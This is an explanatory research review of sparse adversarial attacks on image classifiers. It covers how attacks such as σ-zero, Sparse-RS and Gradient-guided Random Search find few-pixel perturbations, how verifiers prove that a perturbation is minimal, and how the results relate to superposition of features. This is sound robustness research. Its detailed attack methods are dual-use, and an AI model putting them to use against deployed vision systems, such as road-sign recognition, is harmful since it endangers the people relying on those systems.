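# What minimal sparse adversarial perturbations reveal about a network's internal representations

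## What is a sparse adversarial perturbation, and what could it say about a network?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer without changing the correct one. Most research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, scores each class on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Altering a few pixels can change its answer from "dog" to "cat" while people still see a dog. A perturbation is sparse if it changes very few of the input numbers, in some cases a single pixel. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives two physical examples: broken pixels on an LED screen, and stickers on a road sign that make a self-driving system fail.

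Much of this work is about security, but the same perturbations can also be used to study networks. If changing five numbers out of thousands is enough to change a network's answer, those five might show what the network relies on. More ambitiously, they might show how it stores concepts, and in particular which concepts interfere with each other.

It is hard to check that a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which the right answer is the class with the largest sum of inputs, so they could recompute it after every perturbation. Photographs have no such formula, so researchers keep the perturbation small and assume that the content survives. That assumption needs care with sparse perturbations, which often change their few pixels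 a great deal. For example, a bright green dot on a dog's ear is easy to see, but the image still shows a dog.

### How large is a perturbation?

A perturbation can be "small" in several senses. For example, an image might consist of four brightness values, each between 0 and 255, to which we add the perturbation (0, 30, 0, −40). The perturbation's L0 size is the number of values it changes by any amount, which is 2. Its L2 size is its geometric length, the square root of 30² + 40², which is 50. Its L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, which is 40.

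The perturbation (25, 25, 25, 25) again has an L2 size of 50, but its L-infinity size drops to 25 and its L0 size doubles to 4. So a limit on L2 or L-infinity size does not favor perturbations that leave some entries unchanged. Attacks that work under such a limit are called dense attacks, and they typically distort almost every pixel slightly, as Modas (2022) describes in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*. A sparse attack searches for a perturbation of small L0 size. L0 size ignores how much each entry changes, so the changes may be large. The entries that a sparse attack changes are called its selected inputs.

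The L0 size of a perturbation depends on which unit is counted. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values in total. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts the colour values separately, while Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its colours is. Changing all three colour values of one pixel therefore gives an L0 size of 3 by the first convention and 1 by the second. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) counts whole groups of neighbouring pixels for some of its attacks.

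The *σ-zero* attack needed to change a median of only 11 of an image's 3,072 colour values to fool one CIFAR-10 classifier that its developers had hardened against attacks. The median was 5 for ResNet-18, an ordinary network trained on the much larger photographs of the ImageNet collection.

### What does an attack aim for?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, a targeted attack only if it gives one particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. Both goals can be expressed through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes or, for a targeted attack, minus the score of the chosen class. If a classifier scores a photograph of a dog at 7 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 1 for "lorry", the untargeted margin is 2 and the margin against "lorry" is 6. An untargeted attack has to push its margin below zero. A targeted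 attack must do the same and also get the chosen class's score above all the others. The choice matters for anyone who hopes to learn about concepts, because a targeted attack fixes in advance which two classes we are supposed to learn about from the selected inputs, whereas an untargeted one leads to whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

There is also a choice about what to hold fixed. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attack programs, divide attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks get an allowance, say 100 pixels, and look for the perturbation within it that causes the greatest error. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes any error at all. Writing $x$ for the image, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $y$ for the correct class and $f$ for the network's answer, the sparse version of the minimum-norm problem is

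$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

with the further condition that every changed entry remains a legal brightness. The difference bears directly on interpretation. A fixed-budget attack may spend all 100 pixels on a picture where seven would have done, and then most of its selected inputs are there to make a wrong answer more wrong.

A minimal perturbation, in the strict sense, has the smallest L0 size of any successful perturbation. Finding one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore use approximations, and normally nobody can be sure that the result is minimal. The result is only an upper bound. If an attack fools the network by changing 11 values, the true minimum is 11 or fewer. *AttackBench* estimates the minimum for each image by taking the best result from over a hundred attack implementations.

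### Why sparse perturbations looked easier to read

A dense perturbation, when plotted, usually looks like faint static over the whole picture. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) objected that such attacks distort all the pixels, "leaving little room to interpret the additive perturbations". A sparse attack gives a short list of places to look at, and they proposed using it to identify the pixels most critical for fooling a network. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) had already introduced an attack on groups of pixels and reported that it picks out "minimally sufficient regions" for success. Modas likewise expected the localised nature of sparse perturbations to reveal important parts of an image. The *σ-zero* paper goes further, suggesting that such attacks could offer "a different understanding of the model's inner workings".

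Heshmati and colleagues point out that when an attack minimises only the number of pixels, the pixels it picks tend to be scattered across the image and do not form a region that a person can recognise, such as an ear or a wheel. They therefore make the attack choose neighbouring pixels together. The resulting pictures are more readable, but some of that readability comes from the researcher's rule about neighbours rather than from the network.

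Attribution methods have a similar purpose. They score each input by how much it contributed to the network's output, which for a photograph gives a kind of heat map. A sparse attack instead produces a set of inputs and new values for them that together are enough to change the network's answer.

### Features, superposition and interference

All of this concerns the input. To ask about internal representations one needs a picture of what happens between the pixels and the scores.

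A network computes its scores in stages called layers, and the intermediate numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its activations. If a layer has 512 activations, each image corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks trained on artificial data, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work with the hypothesis that a network represents features, which are properties of the input such as "has fur" or "is written in French", as directions in this space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activations move along its direction. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, the activations $h$ are roughly the sum of all the $a_i v_i$.

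This is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it, not a definition that settles every case. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what a feature is and kept several working definitions. (Papers on sparse attacks add to the confusion, because they often use "feature" for a raw input value such as the red of one pixel. That is a different thing, except in toy networks where researchers feed the features in directly, one per input.)

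A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A layer with 512 dimensions can represent more features than that only if some of their directions are not at right angles. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions in this way is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues observed it in a network that had only two dimensions to represent five features. When all the features were active all the time, the network learned to represent the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network represented additional features at oblique angles.

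The price is interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the readout of another. To read out feature $j$, one measures how far the activations extend along its direction. If all directions have length 1, Stevinson and colleagues write the result as

$$v_j \cdot h \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The readout of feature $j$ equals the activation of $j$ plus the sum of all the other activations, each multiplied by its feature's overlap with $j$. The overlap $v_j \cdot v_i$ is 0 when the two directions are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is smaller, and negative when it is larger.

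A made-up layer with two dimensions and three features shows what this does. The feature "fur" has the direction (1, 0), "wheels" has (0.6, 0.8) and "water" has (0, −1). A picture of a lorry on a dry road activates only "wheels", with strength 1, so the activations are (0.6, 0.8). The readout for "wheels" is correctly 1, but the readout for "fur" is 0.6 and the readout for "water" is −0.8, though the picture contains neither. If the lorry is in a flooded street instead, "water" is also active with strength 1, and the readout for "wheels" falls to 0.2, even though "wheels" is still active with strength 1.

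The damage is limited on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once and most terms of the sum are zero. But Stevinson and colleagues argue that an attacker can craft an input that activates features in combinations that natural data never produce, so that many small overlaps add up in the same direction.

In networks that people use, superposition is hard to avoid at the last layer. The ImageNet version of ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. In earlier layers, nobody has a list of the features to count. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, state that there is no direct way to measure superposition in real models. They use proxies, chiefly the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations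 from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. A larger error with the same number of active entries suggests more superposition, but it could also have other causes.

### What could the selected inputs be evidence for?

Suppose a sparse attack changes five colour values in a photograph of a dog, and the classifier now labels it "cat". One could take this as support for any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

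The weakest claim is one of sensitivity, that the output depends on these inputs. A successful attack establishes this for the image and new values it used. If the perturbation is truly minimal, it also establishes that changing only four of the five values, in any way, would not have been enough. Another set of five might have worked just as well, so these five are not necessarily special.

A claim about direction is a claim that the selected inputs move the activations along a particular internal direction, such as one for pointed ears. To support it, researchers have to record the activations before and after the attack and compare the shift with a direction identified by other means. This is fairly easy at the last layer, where the weights for each class give a direction with a known meaning, which is why Stevinson and colleagues worked there. In earlier layers, researchers depend on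 tools like sparse autoencoders, which introduce their own errors.

Sparse perturbations would be most interesting if they revealed sharing, where two unrelated concepts at least partly share a direction, so that evidence for one disturbs the readout of the other. In the formula above, the readout of feature $j$ would change while its own activation $a_j$ did not. But we can measure only the total on the left-hand side. Splitting it into the feature's own activation and the interference requires knowing the other features and their directions. This is possible in toy networks because the experimenter supplies the features. In a trained image classifier, the split is mostly guesswork, or at best an estimate based on a dictionary of features that may be incomplete.

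Sensitivity does not imply sharing. For example, a kitchen lamp is sensitive to its switch, since flipping the switch turns the lamp off. A meter on the right wire would also show the current stop, which corresponds to the claim about direction. But neither observation shows whether the lamp and the oven are on the same circuit. To test that, you would leave the lamp on, turn on the oven and see whether the lamp dims.

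A few pixels can change an image classifier's answer for many ordinary reasons. Suppose most pictures of boats in a training set carry a photographer's stamp in one corner. A network trained on them may well learn to treat the stamp as evidence for "boat", and then adding a few pixels of the stamp to a picture of a car could change the answer. This perturbation would reveal a spurious correlation that the network learned from its data, which it could have learned even if it represented every feature at right angles to all the others. Many researchers attribute adversarial perturbations in general to similar patterns, which help to predict the class in the training data but are brittle and mean nothing to a person.

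If adversarial perturbations always worked through interference, this distinction would matter much less, because every successful attack would be a sign of sharing somewhere in the network. Some writers come close to that view. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) credits Gorton and Lewis with demonstrating that adversarial examples arise from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change. Elhage and colleagues noticed the connection in their toy networks but were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks it explains. The cautious position seems the right starting point. Even on the stronger view, a successful attack would show only that some features interfere, and finding out which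 would take further work.

Elhage and colleagues, and later Stevinson and colleagues, tested the link between attacks and interference with dense attacks, which can alter every input but limit the L2 or L-infinity size of the change. Such attacks are well suited to exploiting interference because they can combine small contributions from many overlaps. A sparse attack has to get its whole effect from a handful of inputs, and these tests don't show whether those inputs follow the same overlaps.

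## How are the smallest sparse perturbations found?

A sparse attack must choose which inputs to change and what values to give them. Choosing the values is easier, because the attack may change an input by any amount, and many attacks push it to one end of its range. Choosing the inputs is much harder, and it is the choice that matters to anyone hoping to learn from them.

### Why the problem is hard

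If a network's margin were a weighted sum of its inputs, choosing which inputs to change would be trivial. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the example 2a − 3b + 7c, where each input can range from −1 to 1. At the current values of −0.3, 0 and 0.65, the sum is 3.95. Moving a to its worst value lowers the sum by 1.4, moving b lowers it by 3, and moving c lowers it by 11.55. These effects are independent, so the best single input to change is c, the best pair is c and b, and a comes last. If the sum were a margin, changing c alone would lower it to −7.6, and the minimal perturbation would have an L0 size of 1.

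In a real network the effect of one change depends on which others accompany it, and a small construction shows how much harder this makes things. Suppose a town wants to post guards at as few street corners as possible, so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. This is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Now build a network with one input $x_u$ for every corner $u$. Each input starts at 0 and may rise to 1. Let the margin be

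$$m(x) = \sum_{\text{streets } (u,v)} \max(0,\; 1 - x_u - x_v) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A street with no changed input at either end contributes 1 to the sum, which keeps the margin positive. So any successful perturbation must change an input at at least one end of every street. Setting the inputs for a full set of guards to 1 makes every term zero and the margin negative. The smallest perturbation that fools this network therefore corresponds to the smallest full set of guards, so any efficient method that always found minimal perturbations would also solve the guard problem efficiently. The terms in the sum are ReLU units, a standard component of image classifiers.

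Papers on sparse attacks tend to assert in passing that finding the smallest sparse perturbation is NP-hard. Cinà and colleagues, for instance, cite a 1997 result by Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda on a related problem, approximating a signal with as few building blocks as possible. Even if the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, the smallest perturbation for a particular photograph may be easy to find.

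Trying every set of pixels quickly becomes impractical as the sets get larger. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, count about 16 billion sets of four pixels, 2.4 trillion sets of five and 320 trillion sets of six. Each set would also need a search for pixel values that change the network's classification.

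The standard tool for searching in networks is the gradient, which gives, for each input, how fast some quantity would change if that input rose slightly. The gradient does not directly help reduce the L0 size, which is a count of changed inputs. Changing one of those inputs slightly more leaves the count the same. The attacks below differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

### Early attacks

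In 2016 Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to choose pixels greedily and push the network toward a particular wrong class. At each step, it considers pixels whose increase would raise that class's score and lower the other scores overall, picks the pair with the largest combined effect, and sets both to their maximum value. It then recomputes the gradients and picks another pair, until the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. JSMA never restores a pixel, even if later changes have made altering it unnecessary.

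Carlini and Wagner (2017) instead start with a dense attack that keeps the L2 size small, then prune the result. For each input, they multiply the change by the gradient to estimate how much that change contributes to the wrong answer. They permanently restore the input with the smallest estimate to its original value, then rerun the dense attack on the remaining inputs, starting from the previous solution. When the attack can no longer succeed, they keep the last successful perturbation. Much as JSMA can't remove an input it added early, this method can't bring back one it discarded early.

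The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) needs only the network's class probabilities, not its gradients. It describes each candidate perturbation with five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and keeps a population of several hundred candidates. To make a new candidate, it takes an existing one and adds half the difference between two others. The new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the network closer to a wrong answer. Because the attack can change only one pixel, it often fails. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, found that it fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 35.2% of images and an ImageNet classifier on 20.5%.

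SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in the same year, approximates the problem with the linear case, which is easy to solve. It uses a dense attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, the surface where the network's classification changes, and treats the boundary as flat there. It then changes the input with the largest weight until the image reaches this flat boundary. If that input reaches the end of its range first, SparseFool moves on to the input with the next largest weight. If the real boundary curves away and the network still classifies the new image correctly, the procedure repeats from that image. How well this works depends on how flat the boundary is.

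### Replacing the count with a smooth function

σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, replaces the L0 count with a function that has a useful gradient:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

Inputs here run from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, nearly a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The function rises smoothly between these, so gradient descent can reduce the sum by shrinking a small change further.

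The attack minimises this stand-in, divided by the number of inputs, plus a penalty. The penalty is the margin plus 1 while the network still gives the right answer, and 0 once it gives a wrong one. The search therefore alternates between lowering the margin until the network errs and trimming the perturbation until the right answer returns.

Each of the roughly 1,000 iterations takes a gradient step, clips the result to valid brightness values, and sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, then gradually rises while the perturbation succeeds and falls while it fails. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation found.

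The smooth function helps the search decide which changes to remove, but it does not produce sparse perturbations without the thresholding. When Cinà and colleagues removed the thresholding, the attack changed about 3,000 of the 3,072 colour values in the median image, most of them minutely, on both of the CIFAR-10 classifiers they used for this test. With thresholding, the medians were 32 and 20.

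### Searching within a fixed budget

Unlike σ-zero, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS are fixed-budget attacks, with an allowance of *k* pixels.

Sparse-PGD, by Zhong and Liu, optimises a mask that selects which pixels to perturb. It stores a colour and a continuous score for every pixel. The *k* pixels with the highest scores form the mask, and only these are changed in the network's input. Gradient steps adjust the scores and the colours in turn, and the attack redraws the mask when progress stalls. The attack has two versions, neither of which is better on every network. The "projected" version updates colours only for pixels in the mask, and the "unprojected" version updates them for all pixels.

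Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, is a random search that, like the one-pixel attack, uses no gradients. It starts with *k* random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour, with every colour channel fully on or fully off. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for other random pixels with random extreme colours, runs the network, and keeps the swap only if it moves the output closer to a wrong answer. It swaps many pixels at a time at first and only one or two towards the end.

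Random search sometimes beats an attack that has access to gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports an example, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on perturbations made by Sparse-PGD, a gradient-based attack. With a budget of 20 pixels, Sparse-PGD left about 75% of 2,000 test images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, which uses random search, left 35%. Testing only with Sparse-PGD would therefore have overstated the network's robustness, because more than half of the images that seemed able to withstand 20 changed pixels could not. Training had made the network's gradients misleading without removing its vulnerability to sparse perturbations.

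For this reason, the usual test of robustness to few-pixel changes is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks. It runs Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, and counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines why an ensemble should be necessary, and treats both kinds of attack as local searches that repeatedly propose a new set of pixels and colours, then accept or reject it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to generate proposals and accepts all of them. Sparse-RS generates proposals without the gradient and accepts only improvements. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose swaps and accepts a swap only if the true margin falls.

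The reason not to trust the gradient further is that it describes the effect of a tiny change, while a sparse attack may change a pixel from black to white. The paper proves that the error in the predicted effect of changing one pixel can be as large as $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the number of colour values per pixel and $\lambda$ bounds how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. In measurements on real classifiers, the predicted effects were a poor guide to the true ones.

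With a budget of 20 pixels, GRS runs as follows. It starts with 20 random pixels in random colours and computes the margin and the gradient. For every pixel $i$ outside the set it computes an add score, the fall in the margin that the gradient predicts if the pixel takes its best extreme colour:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1-x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\big).$$

Here $x_{ic}$ is the pixel's original value in colour $c$ and $g_{ic}$ is the gradient for that value. The first option inside the brackets raises the colour to 1 and the second lowers it to 0. For every pixel already in the set, GRS computes a drop score, which uses the gradient to estimate how much that pixel currently contributes.

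GRS picks the pixels to add and drop at random, favouring high add scores and low drop scores. It standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then draws pixels with probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the standardised score (with its sign reversed for drops). A lower temperature $T$ makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. For additions $T$ is 4, so a pixel with $z = 2$ is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as one with $z = 0$. For removals $T$ is 1, which raises that ratio to about 7.4. The paper uses a lower temperature for removals because the gradient is a more reliable guide to pixels already in the set than to candidates outside it, at least on ImageNet.

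GRS sets the newly added pixels to the extreme colours given by the signs of the gradient, then runs the network on the new image. If the margin has fallen, GRS keeps the swap and uses the gradient at the new image for the next proposal. Otherwise it restores the old set and puts the pixels it just tried on a "tabu" list, so it won't propose them again until it has accepted another swap or run out of fresh pixels. As in Sparse-RS, the number of pixels swapped at once starts at 80% of the budget and shrinks as the search proceeds. The search stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

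A simplified model shows how much the acceptance rule can matter when the gradient carries no information. In the model, an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker, and the attack succeeds once 10 of its 20 changed pixels are helpful. An attack that accepts every proposal succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. An attack that swaps random pixels one at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. The model favors the second attack by assuming that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, regardless of which other pixels are changed. However, the effects of single additions and removals did add up almost exactly at the points the paper measured.

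The paper compared GRS with the ensemble in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, with 10,000 steps for each attack. The table gives the percentage of test images still correctly classified after the attack in six of these settings, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Network and pixel budget | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 pixels | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
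| CIFAR-10, hardened against L-infinity attacks, 20 pixels | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened against L2 attacks, 20 pixels | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, a variant of the same training, 20 pixels | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, hardened against L-infinity attacks, 50 pixels | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

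In 17 of the 18 settings, GRS matched or beat the best single member of the ensemble, and it either beat the full ensemble or came within one percentage point of it. Its lead over the ensemble was statistically significant in 8 settings. The ensemble was clearly stronger in the remaining setting, the classifier in the third row. GRS was also faster. On CIFAR-10 it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the ensemble's three members together.

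GRS gets most of its strength from being selective about which proposals it accepts. When it accepted every proposal, as Sparse-PGD does, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. How it chooses colours and pixels to propose matters far less. In tests of a slightly earlier version on five CIFAR-10 settings, that share rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points when random extreme colours replaced those recommended by the gradient, and by 0.5 to 1.3 points when pixels were chosen uniformly at random. The final pixels therefore depend more on trial and error on the network than on the gradient, which is a reason for caution in reading them as a kind of gradient map.

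The strongest attacks still miss perturbations that exist. On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, GRS broke 66 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 58 that GRS missed. Together they left 31.9% of the images unbroken.

GRS does not return minimal perturbations either, because it always changes as many pixels as its budget allows. On one hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, the earlier version failed on 45% of images with a budget of 5 pixels, 22.5% with 10, 9.5% with 15 and 0.4% with 30. Most of the images that a 20-pixel attack breaks could therefore have been broken with 10, so half the pixels in a 20-pixel set may be unnecessary. Getting close to a minimal perturbation requires repeating the attack on the same image with smaller and smaller budgets until it fails.

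### How far does "minimal" depend on the solver?

Minimum-norm attacks try to find the smallest perturbation in one run, but their results vary widely. Lin and colleagues, who wanted perturbations sparse enough to interpret, compared several attacks on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They recorded how many entries each attack changed on average to fool the network on every image. Their own attack changed 57. It starts from a dense perturbation and learns a weight for every entry, using a smooth approximation to the number of changed entries to push most weights to zero. SparseFool changed 234 entries, Carlini and Wagner's pruning 424, Sparse-RS 758, and SA-MOO 1,392, about 24 times as many as Lin and colleagues' attack.

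Lin and colleagues count colour values, although they call them "pixels". They give 57 as 0.04% of the image. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values, so 57 is 0.11% of the pixels but 0.04% of the colour values. They also show a dense perturbation of 150,523 "pixels", about three times as many as the picture has. Their 57 is therefore not directly comparable with the 50-pixel budget in the table above, which allows changes to as many as 150 colour values.

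Cinà and colleagues found a similar spread on CIFAR-10. On the hardened classifier for which σ-zero needed to change a median of 11 colour values, the median was 16 for an attack that starts from an image of another class and works back towards the original. It was 26 for FMN, a fast gradient attack that works with several measures of perturbation size. For SparseFool it was 3,072, every value in the image.

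The two comparisons rank the attacks differently. Cinà and colleagues find FMN far better than SparseFool, while Lin and colleagues find SparseFool well ahead, with an average of 234 changed entries to FMN's 632. The networks, settings and statistics all differ. Lin and colleagues report averages, which a few images that need many changes can inflate, whereas Cinà and colleagues report medians and count images that the network already gets wrong as needing zero changes. Lin and colleagues did not test σ-zero, so there is no particular reason to think that 57 is close to the true minimum for VGG-16.

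Counting changed pixels instead of changed colour values can also reverse a ranking. Cinà and colleagues gave σ-zero, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS the same budgets of colour values, and σ-zero did best in 17 of 18 configurations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* sets budgets in pixels. On its hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, σ-zero failed on 19 to 37% of images, while the ensemble failed on 5 to 14%. This is probably partly because σ-zero penalises changes to each of a pixel's three colour values separately, so changing one does not reduce the penalty for changing the other two. A pixel budget counts all three changes as one.

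### When is a perturbation known to be minimal?

Better attacks can only lower the upper bound on the number of pixels that must change. Showing that a four-pixel perturbation is minimal also requires a proof that no change to any three pixels would work. Programs called verifiers can supply such proofs for small networks.

The basic tool is bound propagation. Given a set of pixels that may take any legal value, it computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each activation. If the lower bound on the output margin is positive, no change to those pixels can fool the network. The method is fast, but its ranges are wider than the true ones, so it may fail to prove that a set of pixels is safe even when it is. Exact methods based on mixed-integer programming always reach an answer in principle, but they are much slower.

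Shapira and colleagues check larger blocks of pixels instead of checking each set of four separately. If the network's classification stays the same under arbitrary changes to 34 pixels at once, it also stays the same under changes to any four of them. The blocks must therefore be chosen so that every possible set of four lies inside at least one block. The smallest interesting example uses seven points and seven blocks of three, arranged so that every pair of points lies in exactly one block. Seven checks then replace 21. When a block fails its check, their verifier, CoVerD, splits it into smaller ones, and it uses the exact method only on blocks that are down to the size of the perturbation itself.

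In one run on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, CoVerD replaced 16 billion sets of four pixels with 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels. It had to split some of these blocks, and it completed the proof after about 660,000 checks, which took 23 minutes on eight graphics processors. Many runs for changes to five or six pixels took hours, and 27% of the hardest cases that Shapira and colleagues tried were still undecided after five hours.

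Later work has sped this up. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used the easy linear case to tighten the bounds. If only four pixels in a 34-pixel block may change, the bound needs to include only the four largest contributions. This made CoVerD between 1.2 and 7 times as fast on its most challenging benchmarks. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added a way to rule out cases before choosing all the changed pixels. For example, a single check can rule out every four-pixel perturbation that includes two particular pixels, and the verifier chooses a third pixel only if that check fails. With a limit of 30 minutes per image for most networks, it proved robustness in 98.8% of the cases tried at four pixels and 86.6% at five, excluding images for which a successful attack was already known.

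These results also establish the size of the minimal perturbation for some images, though the paper does not present them that way. Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero on each image and recorded the smallest successful perturbation they knew of. For one network trained on MNIST, the counts imply that this was exactly four pixels for 18 of the 100 images. The verifier proved that no change to three pixels fools the network on those 18 images, so four is the true minimum. The same reasoning gives the minimum for 91 combinations of network and image across the eleven networks that they tested at several budgets, on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

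The results also suggest that good attacks find small perturbations more reliably than the wide spread between solvers implies. In the same eleven networks, there were 940 cases with no known attack of three pixels or fewer, and the verifier proved that none exists in any of them. But the images were small and greyscale, and the networks had 384 to 4,504 neurons. On the one CIFAR-10 network in the study, Deng and colleagues tried three-pixel proofs on five images and succeeded on four.

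If changing one pixel causes a misclassification, the perturbation is minimal without further proof, because every perturbation changes at least one pixel. Using exact results for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that 61 of 70 correctly classified images remain so after any change to a single pixel. For each of the other nine, changing one pixel can cause a misclassification.

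Another kind of certificate extends to larger networks. It comes from having the network classify many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden, and taking a vote. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so it cannot show that a perturbation is the smallest that fools the original network.

For ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the only exact lower bound is the trivial one, that at least one input must change. The larger the perturbation an attack finds, the further it could be from the true minimum. On one hardened ImageNet classifier, σ-zero needed three colour values or fewer for half of the test images, so for those images the result can exceed the true minimum by at most two. A perturbation of 57 values could be the smallest possible, or fifty of those values could be unnecessary.

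## What should a minimal perturbation reveal if features share directions?

In a small linear network, unlike an ordinary image classifier, we can calculate both the minimal perturbation and the overlaps between features. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best dense attack on such a network, and a short extension of their argument gives the best sparse attack. These two results show which inputs an attack should perturb if it works through interference between features.

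### The best dense attack

Each input $x_i$ moves the network's activations along its own direction $v_i$, so the activations are $h = \sum_i x_i v_i$. Each class $c$ has a readout direction $w_c$, and its score is $w_c \cdot h$. Each input is evidence for one class, so inputs and features coincide in this network. The hidden layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the features have to be in superposition.

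Suppose the correct class is $s$, the source, and an attacker wants the network to answer $t$, the target. Adding $\delta_i$ to each input moves the activations by $\sum_i \delta_i v_i$. The target's score therefore gains on the source's score by

$$\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = v_i \cdot w_t - v_i \cdot w_s .$$

The number $g_i$ is the effect of raising input $i$ by one unit. It equals the overlap of that input's direction with the target's readout minus its overlap with the source's readout.

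Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation up to a given L2 size. The sum above is the dot product of $\delta$ and $g$, which equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. With $\delta$ at its maximum length, the sum is largest when the angle is zero, so the best L2 attack changes every input in proportion to its $g_i$.

Without superposition, this attack is unsurprising. If all directions are at right angles and each readout direction matches its input's direction, then $g$ is 1 for the target's input, −1 for the source's input and 0 for all others, so the attack adds evidence for the target, removes evidence for the source, and changes nothing else. With superposition, other entries of $g$ are also nonzero. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the weights that connect all inputs to the output for one feature. These weights are (1, 0, 0, 0,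 …) without superposition and something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, and each small ε lets an attacker change the output through another input.

### The best sparse attack

A sparse attack may change an input as much as its legal range allows, so a large $g_i$ is useful only if there is room to move. If input $i$ can range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the most it can contribute is

$$c_i = \max\big(g_i\,(u_i - x_i),\; -g_i\,(x_i - l_i)\big).$$

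The first option raises the input to the top of its range and the second lowers it to the bottom. As in the earlier example of 2a − 3b + 7c, the contributions are independent, so the best $k$ inputs are the $k$ with the largest $c_i$. Adding contributions from the largest down until their total exceeds the source's lead over the target gives the minimal perturbation. An untargeted attack repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the smallest perturbation.

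Gradient-guided Random Search uses the same formula for its add score, but its gradient changes as the search proceeds. Here $g_i$ is fixed and the ranking is exact.

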